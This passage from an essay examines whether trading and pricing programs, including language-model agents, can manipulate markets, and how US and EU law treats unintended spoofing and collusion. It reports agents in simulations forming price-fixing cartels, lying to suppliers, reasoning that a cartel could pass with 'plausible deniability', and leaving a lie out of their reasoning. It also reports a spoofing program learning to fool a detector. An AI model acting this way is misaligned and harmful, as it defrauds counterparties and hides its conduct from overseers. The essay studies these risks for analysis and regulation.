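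Neural networks are harder to inspect than tables. Richens and Everitt describe a network that developed an internal representation of the Othello board while learning to predict legal moves. When researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match. A trading network might also learn to represent something its designers never labelled.

In the trading experiments that used neural networks, though, a model of minds would have had little to represent. Tsaknaki and colleagues built a market with no traders, where a formula set the price, and the traders in Shearer and Rauterberg's market placed random orders. It is therefore safe to accept the first premise for the simple learners in these experiments. The premise is uncertain for a large network trained on real markets, and false for language models, which represent beliefs.

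### How much the designers supplied

In the second premise, the programs get the credit for finding their strategies. But their designers chose the inputs, actions and rewards, and knew what manipulation was. Perhaps the designers supplied the understanding that the programs lack, much as the designer of a calculator supplies the arithmetic.

This is clearly true of Michael Coscia's programs, which only followed his instructions. They still show that a program can mislead others without having a model of minds while it runs. The learning experiments are meant to show that a program can also acquire such a strategy when nobody gives it one.

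Byrd's contribution is harder to judge. Choosing profit as the reward took no insight into other people, but Byrd also wrote the simulated traders that buy when bids pile up. The learning program practised against this working model of its victims for ten simulated days, though the finished program contained no such model. A firm that trained its program in a simulator would also be giving it a model of its victims to practise against.

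The simulator, however, describes only how traders respond. The imbalance traders follow a rule that turns a set of bids into an order, and none of them represents what anyone else thinks. Byrd's understanding may have made the strategy easier to find, but it did not give the program a model of minds.

#### Random traders in an orderly market

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, showed that a market's rules can make trading efficient even when the traders have no intelligence. Their programs submitted random bids and offers in a simulated auction. A budget rule prevented buyers from bidding more than the asset was worth to them and sellers from accepting less than it cost them. These markets achieved close to 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of business students. Without the budget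 rule, the random traders did much worse.

If an asset is worth $5 to a buyer and costs a seller $6, a trade between them would waste a dollar, and the budget rule prevents it. The auction also gives priority to the highest bids and the lowest offers, so the buyers and sellers with the most to gain are more likely to trade.

Someone who saw only the results might have thought that the traders were anticipating one another. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to infer a model of minds from successful trading. It also supports the objection about designers, because a rule that the researchers imposed accounted for most of the traders' success.

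The comparison is limited because the random traders never learned, and the efficiency was a property of the whole market. Byrd's program did learn, and it kept a particular strategy because it was profitable.

### Deception without comprehension

Animals and plants can deceive even though nobody designed them to. The flowers of some *Ophrys* orchids look and smell like female bees, so male bees try to mate with them and carry pollen from one flower to the next. An orchid has no brain, so it can't represent what a bee wants. Plants with slightly more convincing flowers attracted more males and left more offspring, and over many generations the resemblance improved. Mizuta's genetic algorithm found a pump-and-dump strategy in a similar way.

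The orchid benefits only because bees react to it, and they react because a similar smell usually comes from a female bee. Fake bids likewise work because most bids are genuine. Mimicry also tends to become less effective as mimics become more common, much as spoofing does in Williams and Skrzypacz's model.

Mimicry shows that deception does not require understanding in either the deceiver or a designer. A trading program might still not easily find a deceptive strategy, because a firm has a limited budget for training, whereas natural selection acted on a vast number of plants and bees.

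The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of ability "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that organisms often do things for good reasons that they do not represent. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, but it needn't know that the eggs would hatch into rivals. Similarly, when Byrd's program has shares to sell, it places bids because they attract buyers. Nothing in the program represents this reason, although a person can state it.

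Richens and Everitt seem to disagree, since they head one passage "No competence without understanding". They mean that any sufficiently capable and robust controller must have learned a causal model. An orchid's competence is much narrower, since its flowers would go on imitating the local bees even if those bees disappeared.

Dennett also thought that comprehension comes in degrees, so he might not have drawn a sharp line between a good record of responses and a model of minds. Roughly, he held that something has beliefs if we predict its behaviour better by treating it as if it had them. Suppose all the imbalance traders leave Byrd's market. If the program places bids to make other traders expect a rise, it should stop once there is nobody left to persuade. If it repeats what has been profitable, it should continue until its learned values for those bids fall, or indefinitely if its learning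 is switched off. The program has no input that shows who is in the market, so the second description predicts its behaviour better.

### Are the victims people?

The traders that lost money in Byrd's experiment were programs. Real markets contain people too, but the third premise also requires that those people react to the program's orders and that its profit come from their reactions. Most of Coscia's known victims were trading firms that used fast programs. The owners of those programs lost money, but they may not have changed their behaviour until much later.

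There is separate evidence for each half of the claim. In Veiga and Vorsatz's laboratory markets, a program that traded on a fixed schedule changed what people did, but it lost money on average. In simulations, programs have learned to profit from the reactions of other programs. Researchers could test both halves together by putting a program that learns from profit into a market with human traders. They would need to compare its earnings with those in a market where the people could not see its orders.

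Such a program would not have to distinguish people from other programs, because it would make the same profit whichever had raised the price. Other traders' reactions would only have to be regular enough for it to learn.

Suppose a fake bid is followed by a one-cent rise 75 per cent of the time and a one-cent fall otherwise. A program would need about 12 trials for the average price change to exceed zero by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If people's reactions partly cancel out, as seems to have happened among Camerer's racetrack bettors, the price might rise only 55 per cent of the time. The program would need about 400 trials, and probably many more in a real market, where prices also move for other reasons. By then, some people might have become suspicious and stopped reacting.

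Amazon's Nessie is only a partial example, because the reactions that made it profitable came largely from price-matching programs.

The conclusion is therefore well supported when the victims are programs. In the laboratory markets, programs without a model of minds also changed what people did, but nobody has yet demonstrated a learning program that does this for profit.

### What a model of minds would add

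A model of minds would make new victims easier to exploit. A human spoofer who understands why traders trust the order book can look for other things they trust, such as news reports or analysts' forecasts. A table of profitable actions applies only to the situations where the program learned it. When Eschenbaum and colleagues tested collusive pricing programs outside their training setting, the collusion broke down.

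Mimics have a similar weakness. In 2001, David Pfennig and colleagues reported an experiment with plasticine snakes, some with the bright rings of venomous coral snakes. Predators avoided the ringed replicas only where coral snakes lived. A harmless ringed snake that moved elsewhere could not start imitating whatever the local predators feared. A program with a general model of how prices respond might do better in a new market, but only if prices there responded in much the same way as in the old one.

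A model of minds would also help a program anticipate reactions it had never observed. When the Korea Exchange stopped publishing total volumes, a spoofer who read the announcement could work out immediately that huge bids far below the market price would no longer fool anyone. A learning program would have to try such bids and see them fail. Planning alone would not solve this, because a program that plans from past price responses has no data on how traders will react when their screens show different information.

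Concealment is also easier for someone who can imagine what an investigator will think. A trader might vary the size of their fake orders or prepare an innocent explanation in advance. But a program can learn some concealment from results alone. In work that Byrd cites, Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman trained a spoofing program together with a detector, and the program learned to disguise its orders as market making. This disguise might fail against a detector that looked for something else, whereas a person could delete incriminating emails before ever meeting an investigator.

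## Trading and pricing agents built on language models

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of human writing to continue a piece of text. When asked why a large bid might attract buyers, it can describe what those buyers probably believe, and it can write down reasons for its own choices. It becomes an *agent* when given a goal and the means to act, such as placing orders or changing prices. Byrd's spoofing program had both, but it could not describe anyone's beliefs or give reasons for its choices.

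### Where people already use them

American brokers began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026. Robinhood had done so for less than a month when lawmakers wrote to the SEC on 23 June (Miczulski, *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*). Two Democratic members of Congress, Foster and Sherman, and five colleagues sent 13 questions (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Among other things, they asked what analysis the SEC had done of whether particular AI models can comply with securities law, including the rules on manipulation, and whether agents with similar training data or goals could contribute to herding or manipulation. They also noted that brokers disclaim any duty to supervise or audit the agents. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), nobody yet knows whether such an agent gives "investment advice" in the legal sense.

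The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a blog post by elmerdata.ai (2026), reports finding no public reply as of 13 August.

Less is known publicly about professional trading desks. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues write in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, that institutional investors already use AI to process market data and generate trading signals. This falls well short of letting a language model place the orders. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer write in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that some companies outside finance have adopted generative AI pricing tools, including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

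There is little research on live trading, and as with the simple learners, most of the evidence comes from simulations. Of the 185 studies that Xia and colleagues surveyed, 80 tested a system's own trades in a backtest, a simulation or a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that records coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

### Two sellers and a change of wording

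Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the simulated market where Calvano's Q-learning programs had learned to collude. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received its own notes from the previous round, along with its sales, its profits and both sellers' prices for up to the last 100 rounds. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents could not send each other messages and were not told in their instructions that the rival was a program.

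The researchers compared two sets of instructions, or *prompts*. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The first repeated that profit was important and told the agent not to undermine it. The second invited riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Over 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with the first prompt, and profits came close to those of a monopolist. When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether undercutting usually sells more, they consistently answered yes, so the extra sentence in the second prompt told agents nothing new. It presumably made undercutting more prominent. A shopkeeper choosing between the two prompts would have no reason to suspect that one would lead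 to higher prices. The main results also held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

As with Calvano's programs, high prices alone did not establish collusion, so Fish and colleagues looked for signs of punishment. They estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. A $1 price cut by a rival was associated with the agent cutting its own price in the next round by about 10 cents under the first prompt and about 2 cents under the second. They read this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments in which agents respond more strongly under the first prompt.

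The agents' price cuts are weak evidence of punishment, because a seller that cared only about the next round would also cut its price when its rival did. In this market, near the competitive price, that seller's best response to a $1 cut would be a cut of roughly 40 cents. The agents cut by less than that, so their responses don't show punishment. Better evidence comes from the agents' notes, which the researchers could rewrite.

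### Cartels by email

Calvano's programs and Fish's agents could communicate only through prices, but agents tested by the company Andon Labs can also use email. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. In the arena version, several models, none of them told to fix prices, run machines at the same location and can write to one another.

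Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism quotes the model's output: "My pricing coordination worked!" Later Claude models varied a great deal.

| Model | Setting | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Andon Labs' other business simulations | Formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same simulations | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs |
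| Claude Opus 5 | Arena, six games | Proposed or joined cartels in all six |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Arena, four games | Rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part |

The first two figures come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make proposals, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

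The figures for the last two models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5's rivals in those games, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. All three lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

Some of the cartels were unstable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals. Each side had the same incentive to cheat as the two traders in the earlier example.

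Agents have used chat as well as email in this way. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes a simulated auction with an optional chat channel, in which models from every major developer set price floors together. Their instructions were to maximize profit and did not mention collusion. One seller proposed that all of them ask 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. This is an ordinary cartel with an explicit proposal, whereas prices in Fish's experiment rose without any such proposal.

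Unlike the Q-learners in the other experiments, a language model may notice that it is in a simulation, which is a weakness of these studies. Fable 5 referred to the simulation and reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. A model that discounts simulated harm might behave better with real customers, but it might also fail to recognize that they were real.

### Language models in asset markets

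Researchers have mostly used simulated asset markets to test whether language models trade sensibly. This matters for manipulation because a manipulator needs other traders to react. In Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), language models share a market with traders such as value investors, momentum traders and market makers. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the paper's main warning is that agents with similar prompts behave in correlated ways that could affect stability. Many small investors using the same app could then respond to a price move as if they were one large trader.

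In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built markets entirely out of such agents, using 14 models. In most sessions, 20 copies of one model traded a single stock for 20 periods. Each copy started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, averaging 0.7, and cash earned 5 per cent interest. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 in every period, and the agents had enough information to calculate this.

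Bubbles formed anyway in some sessions. The agents based their price forecasts heavily on recent price changes, and during bubbles they wrote in their notes about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Prompts designed to suppress these habits made the bubbles smaller, and prompts designed to strengthen them made the bubbles larger. Language models could therefore act as the positive-feedback traders that momentum ignition depends on, even if they never start a price move themselves.

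*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found, despite its title, that prices moved closer to the asset's value when language-model traders replaced noise traders, who place random orders. Random orders are easy to improve on, so language-model traders could produce this result and still chase prices.

#### The same choice for both kinds of program

Anand and colleagues gave Q-learners and language models the same decision, whether to withdraw their money early from a fund. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets that are hard to sell quickly, which hurts the investors who stay, so each investor has more reason to leave if others are leaving.

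When the fund's prospects were very good or very bad, both kinds of program behaved as theory predicts. In between, the best choice is to stay or leave according to what everyone else does. The Q-learners settled on a sharp cut-off, all leaving below it and staying above it. The language models split because copies with identical prompts made different predictions about what the others would do, and each acted reasonably given its prediction.

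The results changed when the fund could default. In a hypothetical example, staying pays $130 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of $117, while leaving pays a guaranteed $100. A language model can calculate this and stay, but a Q-learner that meets a few defaults early on may learn to leave. Anand and colleagues found this kind of excessive withdrawal among the Q-learners and compare it to Dou's over-pruning traders, which gave up large orders.

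Being able to reason about other investors thus made coordination harder in the middle range. In Fish's market the agents could watch each other's prices for 300 rounds, while here they had to guess. When each language model instead received a slightly different private signal about the fund's prospects, the models formed similar beliefs about one another and coordinated without practice. Coordination among these agents seems to depend heavily on the information they share.

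### Do they spoof without being asked?

The best direct test so far found no spoofing. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two recent Claude models ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions. The models had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply in some sessions and act as market makers in others. Automatic rules checked their orders for spoofing, layering and *self-matches*, in which a trader's buy order meets its own sell order, and flagged only self-matches.

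The models matched their own orders simply because they placed new orders that crossed their own waiting quotes, although self-matching can also be a way of faking activity. The sessions were short, with one decision a minute for 12 minutes, and the models had no training on profit from this market. Byrd's Q-learner had ten simulated days of such training before its test. The result shows that two models did not try spoofing right away, but not what they would do after months of pressure to make money.

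A program that learns from profit can also use a language model as a tool. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a reinforcement learner that controlled a language model posting on a simulated social feed. Another trader bought and sold according to the mood of the posts. The learner learned to influence that trader and raised its profit by about 50 per cent. It only had to learn which kind of post raised its profit, because the language model could already write cheerful ones.

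### Speed, new markets and written traces

Dou's Q-learners needed at least 20 million rounds to settle on a strategy, while Fish's agents reached high prices within 300 rounds with no training in their market. Fish's agents had a head start because their language model had already learned from a great deal of human writing about business.

Collusion between language-model agents also carries over to new settings more easily than it did for the pricing programs that Eschenbaum and colleagues tested. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when the two sellers used different kinds of agent, when demand was noisy or uneven, and when they replaced the shops with auctions. But the behaviour also depends on the prompt and the model. One sentence in the prompt changed prices substantially, and Opus 5 and its successor behaved very differently in the arena. A firm that updates its model may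 therefore change how its agent competes, even if it keeps the same instructions.

The third difference is that language models leave text behind. An investigator examining Byrd's program would find 768 numbers, but if an agent emails a rival to propose a price floor, the investigator can read the proposal. Tacit collusion leaves much less written evidence. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans Fish's agents wrote mentioned a price war. Many of the others were ones any honest seller might write, such as those about keeping the price in a profitable range.

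### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Such text is useful evidence of why an agent acted only if the reasons in it influenced the agent's actions. Fish and colleagues tested this with a method they call *implantation*. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes, and let it set the price again. They did this with each of three sentences, for both agents, at 12 early rounds of all 42 runs, which gave 3,024 new prices.

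Prices rose by an average of about four cents on a product that cost $1 to make, or roughly 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Erasing the notes might have caused some of the rise. But when the researchers erased the same notes but implanted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about four cents, so the content of the sentences must explain the difference between the two results.

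There is other evidence that the text matters. The agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets traded more closely in line with their own price forecasts than human investors usually do. Anand and colleagues inferred the model's beliefs from its reasoning before each decision, rather than asking it afterwards, when it might invent a justification.

An agent's written reasons may still be incomplete. Implantation shows that a planted sentence can change a price, but not that the sentences the agent wrote for itself caused its original price. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, the implanted warnings raised prices by only about two cents with the first prompt, compared with nearly six with the second. The researchers suggest that agents with the first prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars, although they rarely wrote about them. If so, part of what kept prices high never appeared in the agents'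 notes.

A model's general statements about itself are even weaker evidence of how it will behave. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, its answer was no, though the same family of models had just done something close to that.

Early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". It later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Read literally, the second passage is a plan to conceal a cartel, and it would count against a human trader in court. But the model might have been imitating how people talk in such stories, and its decision to collude might have come from something other than the reasoning in that passage. We can't tell which from the text alone, though rerunning the simulation with the passage removed would help.

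An agent's reasoning sometimes omits the evidence an investigator is looking for. Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had actually paid by about a fifth and called the results "counter prices" in its reasoning about a negotiation. In its email to the supplier, it presented them as prices a previous distributor had charged. Its reasoning didn't mention a lie, and Andon Labs identified one by comparing the email with the prices the model had paid.

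## Who is responsible when nobody intended the manipulation

Legislators wrote most of the law on manipulation for people, who have intentions. An agent built on a language model may leave emails that a court can read, but a program that learns only from profit leaves its orders and a table of numbers.

Suppose a firm trains a learner like Byrd's on profit alone and lets it trade American futures and American and European shares. After some weeks, the program begins to place large bids whenever it has something to sell and to cancel them once it has sold. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knows about it. Later, the firm's monitoring software flags the pattern, and a compliance officer emails the head of trading, who leaves the program running.

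### Intent in American law

Most manipulation charges in the US require *scienter*, a guilty state of mind. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main anti-fraud provision for shares, bans "manipulative or deceptive" devices. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a violation requires intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Appeals courts have since accepted recklessness too, which they usually define as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger the person knew about or that was too obvious to miss.

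The spoofing ban for futures is harder to break by accident. In 2010 Congress defined spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". A neighbouring clause bans "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading around the close, but the spoofing definition doesn't mention recklessness. The CFTC's guidance of May 2013 therefore requires some degree of intent beyond recklessness. It also doesn't count cancelling the rest of a partly filled order in good faith as spoofing.

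The invented firm's trading records would look much like Michael Coscia's. His records helped to prove what he intended when he commissioned his programs, but the firm may have had no such intent to prove. American courts normally judge a company's intent by that of its employees. If no employee meant the program to place bids and cancel them, the firm probably did not spoof as the statute defines it, however many bids the program cancelled.

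A court could look instead at what the programmer knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal did this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. This was sensible because the program followed fixed rules, but the programmer of a program that learns may know only that it will repeat whatever has been profitable.

Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes how hard it is to establish intent under Section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute in US law when a program develops a manipulative pattern by itself. The doctrine has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", according to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026).

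Under the older law on futures manipulation, the CFTC had to prove that a trader could move the price, that the price was artificial, that the trader caused this, and that they specifically intended it. It won one case in 37 years under that law. Rule 180.1, a broader rule adopted after the 2010 reform, bans manipulative or deceptive devices in futures trading and requires only recklessness. A trading program's bids could fall outside the spoofing ban for lack of intent and still break this rule.

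Since Byrd's experiment, a firm accused of recklessly deploying a profit-seeking program can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it learning to spoof. But no public case shows a program learning to do this in a live market, and a court might well decide that a few simulations had not made the danger obvious.

For shares, the SEC can also bring a case based on negligence alone. Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933 bans practices that operate as a fraud on a purchaser, and the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that this provision does not require scienter. It could apply when a program sells shares to buyers misled by its fake bids, if the firm failed to take reasonable care. It fits less well when the program places fake sell orders so that it can buy shares at a lower price, because the victims are then sellers. The provision does not cover ordinary commodity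 futures.

### Misleading signals in European law

Article 12 of the EU's 2014 Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation to include any order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. It also covers orders that secure an abnormal or artificial price. Both provisions concern the effect of the order, and neither mentions intent. But the provision on spreading false information applies only to someone who knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false or misleading.

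The Regulation provides a defence for traders who can establish that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the national regulator has formally accepted. Regulators have accepted few practices.

British courts reached a similar result under the UK's own earlier market abuse law. In *Winterflood Securities v Financial Services Authority* (2010), the Court of Appeal rejected a market maker's argument that it could not have manipulated a share price unless that was its purpose.

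The learner's bids can mislead other traders even though anyone quick enough could trade with them, as Coscia argued about his own. A human spoofer's bid is usually considered misleading because it suggests a wish to buy that the spoofer does not have. The program has no wishes, but other traders read a large bid as evidence of demand that will probably last, and this program reliably removes the bid once it has sold. An investigator can establish that pattern from the trading records without attributing a mind to anyone.

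The detailed European rules are less consistent on intent. A 2016 regulation that supplements Article 12 describes layering and spoofing partly as placing orders with "no intention" of executing them. This is an example of manipulation, so the absence of intent should not excuse the invented firm, but a defence lawyer would cite the wording to argue that it does.

The firm could therefore face an administrative penalty even though nobody knew about the manipulation. The maximum fine that national regulators can impose on a company for manipulation must be at least €15 million or 15 per cent of annual turnover, and regulators take the degree of responsibility into account. A separate directive requires member states to make manipulation a crime, but this requirement covers only cases that are both serious and intentional.

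European firms also have duties before anything goes wrong. They must test their trading algorithms for unintended behavior, monitor them in real time, run automated surveillance for manipulation, and be able to cancel all their orders at once. A firm that neglects these duties breaks the law even if its program never places a fake bid.

#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Because the effect is enough, a firm could break this rule without wanting to harm anyone. The European Commission also accepts, in its 2025 guidelines, that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training.

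The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI might cover a fake bid that led someone to overpay badly for shares. But the word "purposefully" in the ban is hard to apply to a learning program that has no purpose. Many victims of spoofing are themselves programs, which do not make informed decisions in the sense the ban requires. A loss of a cent or two per share may also be too small to count as significant harm. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance pricing but not trading. The ban could apply to price signals in an unusual case, but the Market Abuse Regulation is a much better fit.

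### Collusion still needs an agreement

The invented firm acts alone, so the main rules against collusion don't apply to its spoofing. They could matter if its trading program and a rival's settled into mutual restraint, as the programs that Dou and colleagues trained did. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans a "contract, combination… or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Firms that only notice and match each other's behaviour do not break it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", which fall short of an agreement but still require some contact or mutual understanding.

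Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling the programs' behaviour collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the researchers themselves say there was none. He also asks how there can be wrongdoing without intent. He is largely right that existing competition law requires an agreement. His wider point about intent is weaker, since speeding and many kinds of pollution are offences whatever the offender intended.

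Recent American statutes target shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing others into adopting its recommended prices. It also helps lawsuits over such conduct survive an early motion to dismiss. A 2025 New York law bans landlords from setting rents with software that performs a "coordinating function" for several owners, if they do so knowingly or with reckless disregard.

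Both laws would fit RealPage better than they would fit two trading programs that different firms had trained separately, because those programs share no algorithm and exchange no private data. California's law concerns the prices of products and services, so it also may well not cover orders for shares.

### After the alert

Once the head of trading has read the compliance officer's email, the firm faces much greater legal risk in the United States. Letting the program run now resembles what Coscia did, because the head of trading knows that it places large bids and cancels them, and chooses to let it continue. A prosecutor could argue that he or she intends the cancellations. If the head of trading misunderstood the email or thought it was a false alarm, that might be only recklessness, which is enough for Rule 180.1 but not for spoofing. Deliberately leaving the email unopened might not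 help, because American courts often treat deliberate blindness as knowledge.

In Europe, the alert makes intentional manipulation easier to prove and should increase any fine. The firm must also report suspicious orders, including its own, to its regulator without delay.

The alert changes much less in competition law, because a firm that learns that its program and a rival's are both earning unusually high profits has still agreed to nothing. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that travel agencies could be presumed to have joined a price-fixing scheme if they knew of a message announcing a cap on discounts and did not object. But that message came from the operator of their shared booking system, and there would be no such message between learning programs that never communicate.

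| Rule | Nobody knew | The head of trading knew |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Probably no violation | Probably a violation |
| US rules that accept recklessness | Only if the danger was obvious | Probably a violation |
| US negligence rule, when the program sells shares | Possible if testing was careless | Probably a violation |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Probably a violation | Probably a violation, with a larger fine |
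| EU criminal law | No intentional offence | Possible in a serious case |
| EU duties to test and monitor | Depends on the firm's precautions | Violation likely, because it ignored the alert |
| Competition law, if two learners show restraint | No agreement | Still no agreement |

The American spoofing ban thus gives firms an incentive not to check whether their programs are spoofing. Supervision duties counteract this, but they are incomplete. Brokers with direct access to stock exchanges must have risk controls, and firms registered with the CFTC must supervise their staff, but some firms that trade futures only with their own money need not register. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for testing and monitoring trading algorithms. It withdrew the proposal in 2020 and instead adopted general principles that apply to exchanges.

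### Defining manipulation by its effects

One proposal is to judge trading programs by the harm they cause instead of by intent. Rauterberg (2026), in *AI Alignment, Real Efficiency, and Financial Markets*, argues that securities law uses a mental state and a manipulative act as indirect signs of harm. Advanced programs may do similar harm without either, so he expects that regulators will have to define directly what makes markets useful to society, such as accurate prices and liquidity. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* also proposes a harm-based test, along with "market manipulation bounty hunters" to strengthen deterrence.

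The main objection to a rule based on effects is that honest trading can look very similar to spoofing. Suppose a market maker sells 100 shares to a buyer who seems well informed. It then cancels its large bid at $10.00 and places a new one at $10.02, because it now thinks the shares are worth more. Up to the cancellation, its records look like a spoofer's. Under such a rule, the market maker might have to justify thousands of these sequences a day.

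Market makers could respond to a badly drafted effects test by posting smaller orders. The order book would then have less depth, so each order, including a fake one, would move the price further. Gu and colleagues found that spoofing in simulated markets was more profitable when liquidity was low, so a rule that frightened honest market makers could help the remaining spoofers. Fischel and Ross's 1991 concern about deterring useful trades applies to such a test at least as strongly as to one based on intent.

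This danger seems manageable, since market makers in Europe still quote prices under a test that does not mention intent. This evidence is weak, though, because regulators tend to pursue blatant patterns, in which somebody usually did mean to mislead. An effects test would also have to work in less obvious cases.

It would be harsh to imprison a trader, or fine a firm 15 per cent of its turnover, for a pattern that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but much less harsh to order the firm to stop the program and return the money. Requiring intent for punishment but not for those orders would answer much of the objection, though an investigation is itself expensive for an honest firm.

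### Making firms test their programs, or pay for the harm

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, would rely more on the people who deploy trading programs. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined a neural network called Flo that profits from predicting other traders' orders. Flo might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start to amplify shocks, though this tendency would be invisible on most days.

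Hall argued that trading managers are responsible for such a program and can't excuse themselves by saying it behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it. They chose the complicated program over a simpler one. He recommended training it to follow the regulator's rule book, testing it in simulated markets with other learning programs, monitoring it constantly and giving it a kill switch. A less risky option is to use neural networks to discover trading signals but leave the trading to more predictable programs.

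These duties would give the invented firm a reason to look for spoofing before a regulator did. But tests can miss spoofing if the simulated traders ignore unfilled bids, because spoofing then gains the program nothing and may not appear until the program trades with real traders. A program can also change after passing a test, so Hall wanted testing to continue. He also wanted tests to show whether a program values compliance itself or only avoids getting caught.

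A language model can read a rule book, but Byrd's learner accepts only seven yes-or-no inputs, so its programmers would have to turn the ban on spoofing into a penalty in its reward. That requires a definition of spoofing that a computer can apply, but the definition in American law depends on an intention that the program doesn't have.

*Strict liability* would make the firm pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been. The firm would then have a reason to take precautions that no regulator had thought of, and victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside the program. Requiring the firm to return its profits is a weaker deterrent. If regulators catch the program manipulating the market on one day in ten, and the firm returns only those days' profits, it keeps nine-tenths of the money.

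But the amounts could be very large. In Byrd's simulation with bids of 1,500 shares, compensating the imbalance traders in full would have cost around forty times what the program earned, because most of the money they lost went to bystanders. Supporters of strict liability could reply that the firm caused this damage. But the victims chose to trade on an easily manipulated measure and could have stopped. They would have less reason to protect themselves if somebody else always paid. The harm would also be difficult to measure in a real market, as the dispute over Jane Street's price impact shows.

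Azzutti distinguishes four scenarios according to how far humans are involved:

- an AI trader is the victim of someone else's manipulation
- trading software has unintended consequences of a traditional kind
- people knowingly misuse AI
- an AI trader manipulates the market autonomously

He also recommends a "multi-layered" framework of criminal and administrative liability. Matching the penalty to people's involvement would avoid treating a careless firm like a deliberate spoofer. But if less human involvement always meant a lighter penalty, firms would have another reason to leave their programs unsupervised, so the penalty for the fourth scenario would have to depend on how well the firm had tested and monitored the program. The invented firm starts in the fourth scenario and arguably moves to the third when the head of trading ignores the email.

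### What officials now say

The Bank of England has become less confident in its existing rules. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of "sophisticated forms of manipulation" by trading models in an earlier speech. But in *Engaging with the machine*, she did not think the Bank needed to change its technology-neutral approach to supervising firms yet. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time.

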